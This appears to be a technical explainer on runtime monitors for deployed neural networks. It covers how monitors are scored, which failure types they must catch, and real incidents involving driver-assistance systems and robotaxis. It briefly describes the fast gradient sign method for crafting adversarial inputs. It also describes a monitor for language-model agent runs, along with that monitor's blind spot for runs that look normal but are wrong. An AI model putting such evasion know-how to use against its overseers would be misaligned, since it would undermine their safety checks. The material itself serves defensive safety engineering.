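# Runtime monitoring of deployed neural networks: what monitors must catch and why it is hard to test them

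## What a runtime monitor does and how it is scored

A runtime monitor observes a neural network in use and accepts or rejects each of its outputs. A neural network is a program that gets its behaviour from examples. Engineers might show it a large set of labelled photographs and adjust its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Such networks find pedestrians for cars, runways for landing aircraft and safe ground for drones that need to make an emergency landing. They sometimes make mistakes, and the monitor is meant to stop a wrong answer before the rest of the system acts on it.

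People who build monitors disagree about what a monitor should catch. Some want it to flag inputs unlike the training data. Others want it to predict the network's own errors. A third group, mostly from safety engineering, wants it to check that the whole machine stays within its operating conditions and follows its safety rules. Each group has its own methods and tests. A monitor that does well on one group's tests may do badly in use, where different kinds of failure are mixed together. Why this happens is the central question in the field.

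### Why testing leaves errors behind

Testers can check conventional safety-critical software against its specification. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, give several reasons why this does not work for perception, the part of a machine that interprets camera images and other sensor signals. No one can write down what a pedestrian looks like in pixels. The network learns this from examples, so nobody knows exactly which inputs it can handle. Engineers also struggle to trace why it gave a particular answer, and there are too many possible images to validate it under all the conditions it will meet. Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025), in *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, add that retraining a deployed network for each new kind of failure is impractical. They treat monitoring as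 a complement to testing before release, not a replacement for it.

Many errors can remain. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, trained a small network to find the runway in images from a landing aircraft, then tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways absent from its training data. The network made errors on about 20% of the images. The standard was strict, requiring the overlap between the predicted and true boxes to be at least 70% of the total area they covered, and some of the test images lay outside the system's declared operating conditions.

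Unlike a tester, a monitor doesn't have the correct answers. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) point out that in many other systems a checker can read the machine's true state and compare it with the rule. For perception, the true state might be whether there is a pedestrian ahead, which is what the network is supposed to determine. Monitors therefore have to detect errors indirectly, for example by comparing the output with another sensor, physical knowledge or previous video frames, or by examining the network's computations.

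### High confidence in wrong answers

The obvious indirect sign is the probability that the network attaches to its answer. A classifier, a network that picks one of $K$ classes, ends by computing one raw number per class. These numbers are the logits, $z_1, \dots, z_K$. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier picks the class with the largest $p_i$, and that value is called the maximum softmax probability. It is the simplest confidence score, meaning a number that should be high when the network is right and low when it is wrong. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed it as the baseline for other monitors.

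The softmax output is misleading if read literally as the probability that the network is right. Because softmax uses the exponential function, modest changes in the logits produce large changes in the output. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the first class a probability of 67%. Tripling them to 6, 3 and 0 raises that to 95%, although the order of the classes is unchanged. Training tends to raise confidence in this way. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) explains that the usual training objective rewards a high probability on the correct label. Even after the network classifies almost all its training images correctly, training can still improve the objective by raising the network's confidence, and a large network has plenty of capacity for this.

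Guo and colleagues measured the effect by testing calibration. If a network is well calibrated, 80 of every 100 answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8 should be right. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, an old five-layer network had an average confidence close to its accuracy. A modern 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a 2021 follow-up, describes some underconfident models but still finds that models tend to be overconfident on data unlike the training set.

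*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gives a mathematical explanation for overconfidence on inputs unlike the training data. ReLU networks, a very common design, have units that pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero, so the network computes a function made of linear pieces. An input moved far enough in one direction stays within a single piece, where the gap between the top logit and the others almost always keeps growing, so the top softmax value approaches one. Overconfidence is also easy to produce in practice. When Cheng and colleagues gave 10,000 pictures of clothing to a classifier trained on handwritten digits, it named a digit with a probability above 0.95 for about 4,000 of them. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a digit classifier and got an average confidence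 of 91%.

The score is still useful because wrong answers tend to have somewhat lower values than right ones. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit experiment, wrong answers had an average confidence of 86%, but a randomly chosen right answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one 97% of the time. The figure was 93% on CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of photographs, and 87% on CIFAR-100. A monitor needs only this ranking, provided someone can find the right threshold. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still rated the method as a general-purpose baseline that is hard to beat.

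### The parts of a monitor

Write $f$ for the network, $x$ for an input and $f(x)$ for the output. A monitor is a function $m_f$ that returns 0 to accept $f(x)$ and 1 to reject it. Most monitors have two parts, a confidence score $s(x)$ and a threshold $\tau$:

$$m_f(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s(x) < \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A monitor can compute its score from the network's input, its output or its internal activations, which are the numbers its units produce. Schotschneider and colleagues divide the network into two stages, where the first turns the input $x$ into activations $z$ and the second turns $z$ into the output $y$. Guidance from EASA, the European aviation regulator, makes a similar division, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) summarises as the input, the output and the "situation representation"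 inside the model.

An input monitor might check whether an image is unusually dark or noisy. It can run before the network does, and a separate team can build it, but it has no information about how this particular network will handle the image. The network's activations carry more of that information. Monitors that use them compare the pattern for a new input with the patterns the training data produced. Ferreira and colleagues note that designers have no settled way to choose a layer, that results vary across datasets, and that reading several layers together can take too much computing for a real-time system. Output monitors need little computing when they read only the softmax values. They can also check for inconsistencies, such as an object that flickers in and out between frames, but they have less detail than the inner layers offer. Some designs compare the network's output with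 data from a laser scanner or a second camera.

An alarm is useful only if the system has a good response to it, which most research on monitors does not address. The simplest response is to discard the output and wait for the next one. The system can also hand control to a person, switch to a backup sensor or fall back on a simpler controller. Ferreira and colleagues observe that each option has drawbacks. A human driver may be unable to take over quickly enough, and emergency braking can itself be dangerous on a motorway. A simpler controller is hard to design for a machine that depends on cameras, because it would need another way to detect pedestrians.

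### Learning without examples of failure

According to *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022), people building a monitor usually have no examples of unsafe inputs and fit a one-class classifier, a model that learns the outline of one category without seeing members of any other. They run the network's training images through the network, record something such as the activations in the last layer, and fit a compact description of what they recorded. At run time the monitor rejects any input whose recorded values fall too far outside that description. Other builders collect many right and wrong outputs and train a second program to tell them apart. Ferreira and colleagues describe a monitor of this kind that learns from past occasions when a self-driving car disengaged.

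This is because people who had examples of future failures would normally add them to the network's training set, as *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) points out. The monitor therefore has to catch the failures that nobody foresaw.

The lack of failure examples matters most when setting the threshold. Dang and colleagues found that the literature is vague about how to do this, usually recommending only that the monitor accept a high proportion of familiar data, such as 95%. That choice determines the false alarm rate on inputs like the training set, but not how many failures the monitor will catch, because no failures were used to set the threshold.

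### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose a network processes 1,000 images and gets 100 of them wrong. Its monitor rejects 60 of the errors and 90 of the correct outputs.

| | Monitor rejects | Monitor accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network wrong | 60 (true positives, TP) | 40 (false negatives, FN) | 100 |
| Network right | 90 (false positives, FP) | 810 (true negatives, TN) | 900 |
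| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of errors that the monitor rejects, $TP/(TP+FN)$, here 60/100 or 0.60. Precision is the share of rejections that are errors, $TP/(TP+FP)$, here 60/150 or 0.40. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the monitor rejects, $FP/(FP+TN)$, here 90/900 or 0.10.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that were right, is 0.87. A monitor that never rejected anything would score 0.90, so accuracy is a poor guide when errors are rare. Precision also depends on how rare errors are. If the network made only 10 errors in 1,000 and the monitor kept its recall and false-alarm rate, it would catch 6 errors and raise 99 false alarms, so its precision would be under 6%.

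The Matthews correlation coefficient combines all four cells:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

It ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means perfect verdicts and 0 is the expected value for random rejection. In the example, it is 45,000 divided by about 107,100, or 0.42.

All these numbers are calculated at one threshold. To judge the score itself, researchers move the threshold through its whole range and plot recall against the false-alarm rate. The area under that curve is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic). It equals the chance that the score ranks a random failure as more suspect than a random success, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The 97%, 93% and 87% that Hendrycks and Gimpel obtained are AUROC values. The table above gives only one point on the curve, and a score whose curve passes through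 that point could have an AUROC anywhere between 0.54 and 0.96. If the monitor outputs only verdicts and ties count as half, the AUROC is 0.75.

Most papers report AUROC, which makes monitors look better than they are in two ways. First, it ignores how rare errors are. On the digit images, where the network erred on 1.7% of the test set, the AUROC was 97% but the area under the precision-recall curve was only 48%. Second, as Dang and colleagues stress, a high AUROC suggests that a good threshold exists but does not guarantee that the builder can find it. They tried to find thresholds automatically by maximising the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall (0.48 in the example). In 116 of 864 experiments, the resulting threshold rejected every input in the evaluation set. They attribute this to the mixture of data used for tuning. When 90% of the tuning examples are errors, a monitor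 that rejects everything has a precision of 0.90, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.95.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed measures of what the monitor does to the system around it. They give each prediction two returns. The safety return $R^S$ adds up how safe the machine is in the moments after it acts on the prediction, and the mission return $R^M$ adds up its progress with the task. Let $f^*$ be an ideal network that is always right, and let $\mathbb{E}$ be the average over inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. Then

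$$SG = \mathbb{E}\left[R^S_{(f,m_f)} - R^S_f\right], \quad RH = \mathbb{E}\left[R^S_{f^*} - R^S_{(f,m_f)}\right], \quad AC = \mathbb{E}\left[R^M_f - R^M_{(f,m_f)}\right]$$

Safety gain (SG) is how much the monitor improves safety. Residual hazard (RH) is how far the monitored system still is from the ideal, and availability cost (AC) is the useful work lost. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the network without a monitor.

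Nobody can compute these averages for a real car in a real city, so evaluators approximate them on a labelled dataset of $n$ inputs. In the simplest version an input has a safety return of 0 if the network was wrong and the monitor accepted the output, and 1 otherwise. Its mission return is 0 if the network was right and the monitor rejected the output, and 1 otherwise. The formulas then shrink to

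$$SG = \frac{TP}{n}, \qquad RH = \frac{FN}{n}, \qquad AC = \frac{FP}{n}$$

Dividing safety gain by the network's error rate gives the recall, and dividing availability cost by the network's success rate gives the false-alarm rate. The table compares the example monitor with two trivial ones.

| | SG | RH | AC | Recall | Precision | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example monitor | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
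| Reject everything | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Accept everything | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 |

A monitor that rejects every output removes all of the hazard, but it also keeps the 900 correct outputs from reaching the system. Safety gain therefore means little without the availability cost. The related risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among accepted outputs, here 40 in 850, against the share of outputs accepted. In a real case, one of the monitors that Dario and colleagues attached to their runway detector had a safety gain of 0.040, a residual hazard of 0.162 and an availability cost of 0.066. It caught about a fifth of the errors and rejected about 8% of the correct outputs.

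The simple formulas treat all errors as equally serious, even though some are worse than others. Guerin and colleagues point out that a car reading a 30 speed-limit sign as a 20 matters much less than one reading a stop sign as a 30. To see how much such assumptions matter, they scored the same monitors twice, once by counting errors and once by looking at what happened to the machine.

In one driving simulator test, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars while faults such as smoke, rain or sun flare degraded the camera image. Over 53 runs, the monitor scored well on individual images, with a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of 0.065. But it prevented only half of the collisions, and the car lost 80% of its running time, partly because the first alarm stopped it for the rest of the run.

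A drone experiment by Guerin and colleagues showed that a false alarm can reduce safety as well as availability. The drone has to make an emergency landing, its network proposes landing zones, and the monitor rejects those that seem to contain roads or buildings. If the monitor rejects every zone, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. When they scored the monitor on each zone separately, it had a safety gain of 0.805 and a residual hazard of 0.195. When they scored the landing place finally chosen, the gain was 0.108 and the residual hazard 0.212. On some images the gain was negative, because the monitor had rejected a good landing zone and left the drone with a worse option.

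## The kinds of failure a monitor must handle

Safety gain and residual hazard add all of a network's errors together, although the errors have different causes. A car's network might miss a pedestrian because of fog, a dirty lens, an unusual posture or a flipped bit in the computer's memory. The cause determines what evidence a monitor can use and which response can help. A failure scenario is one kind of circumstance in which the network fails, and a single-scenario evaluation tests a monitor against only one such kind.

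### Ordinary errors and unknown objects

Neural networks make many errors on ordinary inputs. An input is in-distribution if it could have come from the same source as the training data, and a wrong output on such an input is an in-distribution error. When Ferreira and colleagues wrote their survey, the best classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, misclassified about 9% of the test set, which came from the same source as its training photographs. Schotschneider and colleagues attribute such errors to networks that learn irrelevant patterns, have too little capacity or train on too narrow a range of examples.

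An input monitor is of little use here, because the image looks normal. The evidence is in the network's response, which may include a low top score or disagreement with separately trained networks. Because the correct answer is among the network's classes, the system can look for it, for example by switching to another network or taking a higher-resolution image of the doubtful area. Ferreira and colleagues also suggest falling back on a broader class. If the network can't separate "car" from "truck", "vehicle" may be enough for the braking system.

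A novelty is an input whose true class is not among those the network can assign, so the network cannot classify it correctly. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a network trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes in which every pixel has a label such as road or car. Cityscapes has no label for dogs, so when a dog crosses the road, the network has to label it as something else. The clothing pictures that a digit classifier confidently labelled as digits were also novelties.

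A novelty is one type of out-of-distribution (OOD) input, which is an input that differs in kind from the training data. It may produce activations unlike those of any known class, and many monitors check for this. If the network has no label for dogs, a second camera or a cleaner image won't help it identify one. Ferreira and colleagues therefore advise against any response that depends on getting a better estimate. A car can still brake for a solid object that it can't identify. Engineers can add the missing class later, but they must ensure that the retrained network can still do what it did before.

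### Weather, light and faulty sensors

Covariate shift is a change in how inputs look that leaves the right answer unchanged, as when fog makes a pedestrian harder to see. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes a real case. Tesla's driver-assistance software, FSD, relies on cameras alone, and Tesla added a runtime monitor, the "degradation detection system", to recognise when the cameras can't work properly and warn the driver. NHTSA identified nine crashes in glare or other poor visibility, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the monitor missed the condition or warned the driver only just before impact. Tesla's records included further crashes in which the software had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

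These are crash reports, so they can't show how often the monitor worked. Tesla's own analysis found that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, and in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* it asked Tesla for more information about the system's design and testing.

Fog and darkness change simple properties of an image, such as contrast and brightness, so an input monitor has a reasonable chance of detecting them. Software can remove some haze or correct the exposure. A different kind of sensor, such as radar, may help more, but Tesla had begun to phase out radar in mid-2021, so the software had no radar reading to use instead.

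A faulty camera can produce random noise, stuck pixels and shifted rows. Engineers can record the camera's normal noise pattern and look for departures from it. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) separates noise from what it calls anomalies, which are faults so severe that the image loses its meaning. Software can filter a noisy image to make it usable and fill in a patch of damaged pixels, but it can't recover a completely black frame, so in that case the system needs a backup sensor.

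### Familiar objects in unusual forms

On 1 June 2020 a delivery truck overturned on a highway in Taiwan, and a Tesla drove straight into it. According to news reports collected in the AI Incident Database, the car was on Autopilot, an earlier Tesla driver-assistance system, and narrowly missed a pedestrian. Gizmodo's *Tesla Model 3 Drives Straight Into Overturned Truck* (2020) reports that the car seemed to brake only once, just before impact. The article also describes broad daylight and clear weather, so poor image quality doesn't explain the crash.

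Ferreira and colleagues use the term "semantic shift" for cases where an object belongs to a class the network knows but has unfamiliar features or an unusual relation to its surroundings. One of their examples is a pedestrian detector trained on summer images that must then detect people in winter clothes.

The Independent reported a related failure in Phoenix, where two driverless Waymo taxis hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. The pickup was facing backwards behind a tow truck, at an angle across two lanes. Waymo said its software had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. A monitor that checked only whether the network had detected and classified the vehicle could have accepted both outputs. The second collision also shows how a whole fleet can share one weakness, since every car runs the same software.

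Brightness and noise checks can't detect semantic shift. One alternative is an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild its training images. It tends to rebuild unfamiliar content badly, so a large difference between the original and the copy is a warning sign. But the autoencoder may have learned different features from the network it monitors, in which case the two will perform badly on different images.

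Ferreira and colleagues write that neither noise removal nor a backup sensor can deal with semantic shift. This seems right for a second camera connected to the same network, which would give another clear picture of the same odd object, but too strong for sensors that measure distance. A laser scanner would detect a solid surface across the lane regardless of the truck's orientation. Another option is to look for features that stay the same across settings, such as a pedestrian's face instead of the whole clothed body.

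### Inputs altered on purpose

An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered to make the network fail. The alteration can be physical, such as black lines painted on a road so that a network reads them as a lane, or a printed patch stuck on a sign. It can also be a digital change too small for a person to notice. One simple recipe, the fast gradient sign method, starts from an image $x$ with correct label $y$ and computes

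$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\right)$$

Here $L$ measures how wrong the network's output is. For each pixel, the gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction of change that makes the output worse. The attacker moves every pixel a small distance $\varepsilon$ in that direction, so all the changes push the network towards an error.

An adversarial input may produce a confident wrong answer that is also fragile. Schotschneider and colleagues describe a monitor by Liu and colleagues that estimates how far an input can change before the network's answer changes. On small images, this distance was much shorter for adversarial inputs than for correctly classified ones. Another monitor transforms the image and compares the network's outputs before and after. A third checks whether the edges in the camera image line up with those in the network's depth map and labelled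 scene, as they should.

An attacker can adapt to the monitor, unlike a natural hazard such as fog. Ferreira and colleagues expect adversarial inputs to get past general-purpose monitors and recommend specialised ones. Some researchers have tried to undo the attack by ruling out the class that the network chose and searching for the original one. This works only if the monitor has correctly identified an attack, because after a false alarm it would discard the right answer.

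### Conditions outside the design

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of declared conditions under which engineers intend a system to work. For the runway detector in the previous section, Dario and colleagues required clear daylight, distinctive runway markings and an unobstructed view. The aircraft also had to be within three nautical miles, inside a cone-shaped approach path and banked by no more than ten degrees. A steeper bank puts the aircraft outside the ODD even if the network still finds the runway.

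Other instruments often provide the evidence of an ODD violation. Satellite positioning and motion sensors can show that the aircraft has left the cone, so the system can reject the image before the network processes it. Cleaning up the image would be pointless, because the engineers made no promise about how the network would perform outside the cone. The safe response is to stop relying on the network until conditions are back within the limits.

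It isn't always obvious whether a situation falls inside the ODD. On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and left traffic lights dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes request confirmation before proceeding, and so many did this at once that the requests backed up and the delays added to congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the outage also knocked out cellular networks.

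Waymo's designers had planned for a dark traffic signal, and the company says its confirmation procedure had worked in smaller outages. The procedure couldn't handle thousands of dark signals in one day. A monitor that looked at one junction at a time could not have detected this problem. Waymo's fix was to send its cars information about regional outages, which they couldn't get from their own cameras.

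### Failures that leave the image untouched

Some failures begin after the image has reached the computer. A hardware fault can flip a bit in memory and change one of the numbers inside the network. Engineers call this silent data corruption because the program keeps running without an error message. In the common 32-bit number format, flipping one particular bit turns 0.5 into about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$, which could ruin the output, but flipping another changes it by less than one part in a million and would almost certainly make no difference.

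Schotschneider and colleagues describe a monitor by Geissler and colleagues that summarises the spread of activations in the network's layers and uses decision trees to recognise suspicious deviations. An input monitor would miss a hardware fault because the image itself is good. If the fault is temporary, running the same image through the network again should give the right answer. For a permanent fault, the system needs a second processor.

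Missed objects are difficult to catch because an object detector gives confidence scores only to the boxes it returns. If it overlooks a pedestrian, there is no score to compare with a threshold. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) describes a monitor that uses two cameras to find missed objects. When the detector finds an object in one view, the monitor uses the offset between the cameras to calculate where the object should appear in the other. If the detector reports nothing there, it has probably missed the object. The monitor also follows objects from frame to frame and flags those that disappear.

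The system can then act on the view in which the detector found the object. But the check works only if the detector finds the object at least once. If the detector misses a pedestrian in both views and in every frame, its outputs are consistent and the monitor raises no alarm. Yatbaz and colleagues, whose work Schotschneider and colleagues include, look for misses in the detector's activations instead. In a detector for laser-scanner data, they found that the early layers revealed more about misses than the final ones.

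### Slow drift and failures over many steps

A change can also be too gradual to show in any single image, as when seasons change, new vehicle models appear or a lens slowly gets dirty. If a network's error rate rises from 2% to 4%, it will make about two errors in 50 images instead of one, which could easily be chance. In 1,000 independent images, it will make about 40 errors instead of 20, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

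Because a monitor can't count the detector's errors, one design that Rahman and colleagues review uses a second network to predict the detector's average precision over a sliding window of recent images. A longer window gives a steadier estimate but takes longer to reflect a change. The response to slow drift should be less abrupt than emergency braking. Engineers can collect and label recent images and retrain the network, or the system can stop operating autonomously in places where it is predicted to perform badly.

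A robot or software agent may fail through a series of actions that each look reasonable. Rahman and colleagues describe a monitor for small drones that uses both the camera image and the movement between frames to predict when the drone will fail to navigate safely.

A software agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by choosing one action after another. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, reduce each message in an agent's run to an activity, such as search, edit or execute. From past runs they count how often each activity follows each other activity, which gives the estimated probability $\hat{P}(a_t \mid a_{t-1})$ of the next activity given the last. The average surprise of a run with $T$ steps is

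$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log_2 \hat{P}(a_t \mid a_{t-1})$$

A step with a probability of one half adds one bit to the sum, and a step with a probability of 1/32 adds five. If engineers keep separate counts for successful and failed runs, they can compare the two surprise values to see which group a new run resembles more. On SWE-agent, which repairs reported software faults, the monitor could rank failing runs as more suspect than passing ones before the runs finished, so an operator could stop a run early. However, the method discards most of the content of each message, so an agent that edits the wrong file but searches, edits and tests in the usual order would produce a normal-looking sequence.

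### Where the taxonomies disagree

Researchers have classified these failures in several ways. The 2021 benchmark by Ferreira and colleagues divides OOD data into five types: novel classes, adversarial inputs, distributional shifts, noise and anomalies. Their later survey adds in-distribution errors and groups the rest into novelty, shift and adversarial threats. Schotschneider and colleagues list three safety concerns, while Dario and colleagues list three "data threats" that divide the failures differently. The table shows how each scheme would classify the same case.

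| Case | Ferreira and colleagues, 2021 | Ferreira and colleagues, later survey | Schotschneider and colleagues, 2025 | Dario and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on an ordinary image | no category | in-distribution error | generalisation error | in-distribution error |
| Object of an unknown class | novel class | novelty | OOD error | OOD threat (semantic shift) |
| Overturned truck | distributional shift | semantic shift | OOD error | OOD threat (semantic shift) |
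| Fog | distributional shift | covariate shift | OOD error | OOD threat, or ODD violation if the ODD excludes fog |
| Digital adversarial input | adversarial input | adversarial threat | adversarial attack | in-distribution error |
| Aircraft outside its approach path | no category | no category | no category | ODD violation |
| Flipped bit in the computation | no category | no category | no category | physical fault, not a data threat |

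The disagreement over adversarial inputs affects how a monitor scores in tests. The 2021 benchmark counts them as OOD data, so a monitor for unfamiliar inputs fails if it accepts one. Dario and colleagues classify them as in-distribution errors, because the altered image can look just like an ordinary one. Under their definitions, the same monitor could accept the image without failing, and a different monitor would have to catch the error.

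"Semantic shift" causes more confusion. In the later survey by Ferreira and colleagues, it covers only objects from known classes, while Dario and colleagues also include unknown classes. *Trust Your Generator* (2024), which proposes a monitor for several kinds of failure, uses the term for content that has never appeared before. This is close to what the survey calls novelty. Two papers can therefore report results on "semantic shift" after testing different things. The distinction also affects the response, since a better sensor or network might identify an overturned truck when trucks are a known class, but it can't add a missing class.

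Even novelty depends on how specific the network's classes are. The 2021 benchmark gives an unfamiliar type of dog as an example of a novel class. If the network has to name breeds, it has no correct class for that dog. But if its only relevant class is "dog", the correct class is available, and the later survey would call the case a semantic shift.

One image can fit two categories. For example, the runway detector's ODD excludes fog, so a foggy image is an ODD violation. But the ODD monitor that Dario and colleagues built checked only the aircraft's position and angle, because their data contained no weather records. They instead used images with artificial fog to test the other monitors.

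### Why no list of scenarios is complete

Every possible input falls into one of Dario and colleagues' three categories: outside the ODD, inside it but unlike the training data, or in-distribution. The categories help engineers divide up responsibility, but testers can't use them to decide which images to collect. "Unlike the training data" includes the overturned truck, the backwards pickup and countless other scenes that nobody has thought of. No amount of testing can prove that a list of these scenes is complete.

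The categories also apply only to inputs. Dario and colleagues borrow three kinds of fault from safety engineering: interaction faults, which come from the surroundings; development faults, which come from how engineers built the system; and physical faults. They note that most of these faults don't correspond to a recognisable set of images. For example, a flipped bit can spoil the output for any image.

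Whether a change causes failure also depends on its severity. A network may cope with light snow but be useless in heavy snow, and the severity at which failure starts varies between networks. Some testers choose fixed severity levels, so their test sets contain altered images that the network still gets right. *Trust Your Generator* avoids this by increasing the blur, noise, rotation or brightness until the network fails. Every altered image then causes a real error, but the test no longer shows whether the monitor would raise false alarms on milder changes.

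Causes of failure also combine. The San Francisco outage affected traffic lights, phone networks and the queue for confirmation at once. An image might remain readable in light fog or with a little sensor noise, but not with both, because each reduces the contrast the network depends on. Good results on each change alone therefore don't guarantee good results when changes occur together.

The number of mixtures grows quickly. The 2021 benchmark used 19 image changes, such as snow, fog and rotation, on an intensity scale from 1 to 5. Its tests used two intensities for each change. Testing all five would give $19 \times 5 = 95$ single cases. There are

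$$\binom{19}{2} = \frac{19 \times 18}{2} = 171$$

ways to pair two different changes. Each pair has $5 \times 5 = 25$ combinations of severity, which makes 4,275 graded cases. This ignores the order of the two changes, although blurring a noisy image has a different effect from adding noise to a blurred one.

Testing all the pairs would be feasible for a small network. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so the 4,275 cases would require 42.75 million runs. The fastest monitor in the benchmark, together with its network, took about 0.025 seconds per image, so it would need less than two weeks on one computer. The slowest would need almost four months. With three changes at a time, there are 121,125 cases, and the fastest monitor would take about a year. If each of the 19 changes can be absent or present at any of five severities, there are $6^{19} - 1$ cases, or about 609 trillion.

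Many of these combinations would never happen or wouldn't matter. Ferreira and colleagues recommend starting with a safety analysis of the specific application and testing the monitor against every threat the analysis identifies as likely. This makes the job manageable, but the tests cover only the failures somebody foresaw. The 19 changes include no unknown objects, overturned trucks, hardware faults or software agents stuck in a loop.

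### How much of the range existing monitors cover

A survey by Schotschneider and colleagues lists 16 published monitors and the events each one captures. Nine deal only with some form of OOD input, including unknown classes and bad weather. Three detect adversarial inputs. One predicts whether a classification is correct, one looks for missed objects and one detects silent data corruption. Only one of the 16 addresses all three of the survey's safety concerns, and none addresses exactly two.

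The table records what each monitor was designed to catch, so it may understate what some of them could catch. A monitor that predicts whether a classification is correct might work in fog even if it wasn't designed to. The selection is also small and leaves out monitors that require changes to the network. Still, it shows how narrow most of the research is.

The exception is a system for recognising traffic signs by Hacker and colleagues. It combines several monitors, which examine the network's confidence, its sensitivity to small changes in the image, and its saliency map, which shows the pixels that most influenced the answer. Another model uses their results to predict whether the network is likely to fail. But Hacker and colleagues don't list hardware faults or missed signs among the events that even this system captures.

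A second table in the survey groups monitors by whether they examine inputs, internal activations or outputs, and marks every group as addressing all three concerns. The marks apply to each group as a whole, so a single monitor may not address all three. Among the input monitors, for example, Liu and colleagues' robustness check detects adversarial inputs, while an autoencoder by Asad and colleagues detects unfamiliar ones. An engineer who wanted a group's full coverage would have to install several monitors and decide what to do when they disagreed.

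## The view that monitors should flag unfamiliar inputs

Because nobody can list every failure in advance, many researchers build monitors that flag any input unlike the training data. These monitors need only a description of that data.

Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues (2024), in *Monitizer*, give the example of a traffic-sign network trained on pictures from Nevada. In use, it might meet a sign in the rain, a European sign or a billboard with an elephant on it. Its training doesn't show how it will behave on such different inputs. Engineers can sometimes prove that a network's answer will survive small changes to a known image, such as added noise, but these proofs don't cover inputs that are entirely new, and they take too much computation for networks of practical size. Azeem and colleagues conclude that the system must at least recognise that the input is out-of-distribution (OOD) and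 treat the answer as unreliable, however confident the network is.

This approach also suits builders who have no examples of failure, since they can fit the monitor to normal data alone. They can't add every kind of unfamiliar input to the training set. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) notes that there could be infinitely many such examples, and that the network might have to be much larger to learn them all. At run time, the monitor compares the new input with a record of the training data, so it doesn't need the right answer.

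The argument is most convincing for novelties. A classifier with no class for dogs will be wrong about every dog, so rejecting a dog is always correct. Guérin and colleagues, who criticise the focus on unfamiliar inputs, accept this point. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling observe in *Outside the Box* (2019) that training doesn't teach a network to lower its confidence on unknown classes. The network's own confidence is therefore a poor substitute for a monitor. The argument is weaker for fog or unusual light, where the network may still be right.

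### Limits on simple image properties

The simplest monitors of this kind check the input without using anything computed inside the network. For their runway detector, Dario and colleagues computed four numbers for each training image: brightness, saturation (how vivid the colours are), entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. They fitted a beta distribution (a flexible curve for quantities that lie between two fixed values) to each of the four and used it to set lower and upper limits that only the most extreme training images fall outside. At run time, the monitor computes the same four numbers and rejects the image if any of them is outside its limits.

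If each limit cuts off 1% of the curve, the two limits on each property reject 2% of images like those in the training set. The four properties together then reject between 2% and 8%, depending on how often the same image is extreme in more than one property. The monitor rejected about 19% of the 2,212 test images, which showed other runways. The training images covered only 22 runways, so the limits may have been too narrow for ordinary variation between airports.

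An overturned truck on a sunny road could still have ordinary values for all four.

### Rebuilding the input

An autoencoder can detect some of what those numbers miss because it tends to rebuild unfamiliar images badly. It compresses each image into a version too small to hold every pixel, so it has to rely on regularities in its training images to rebuild the original.

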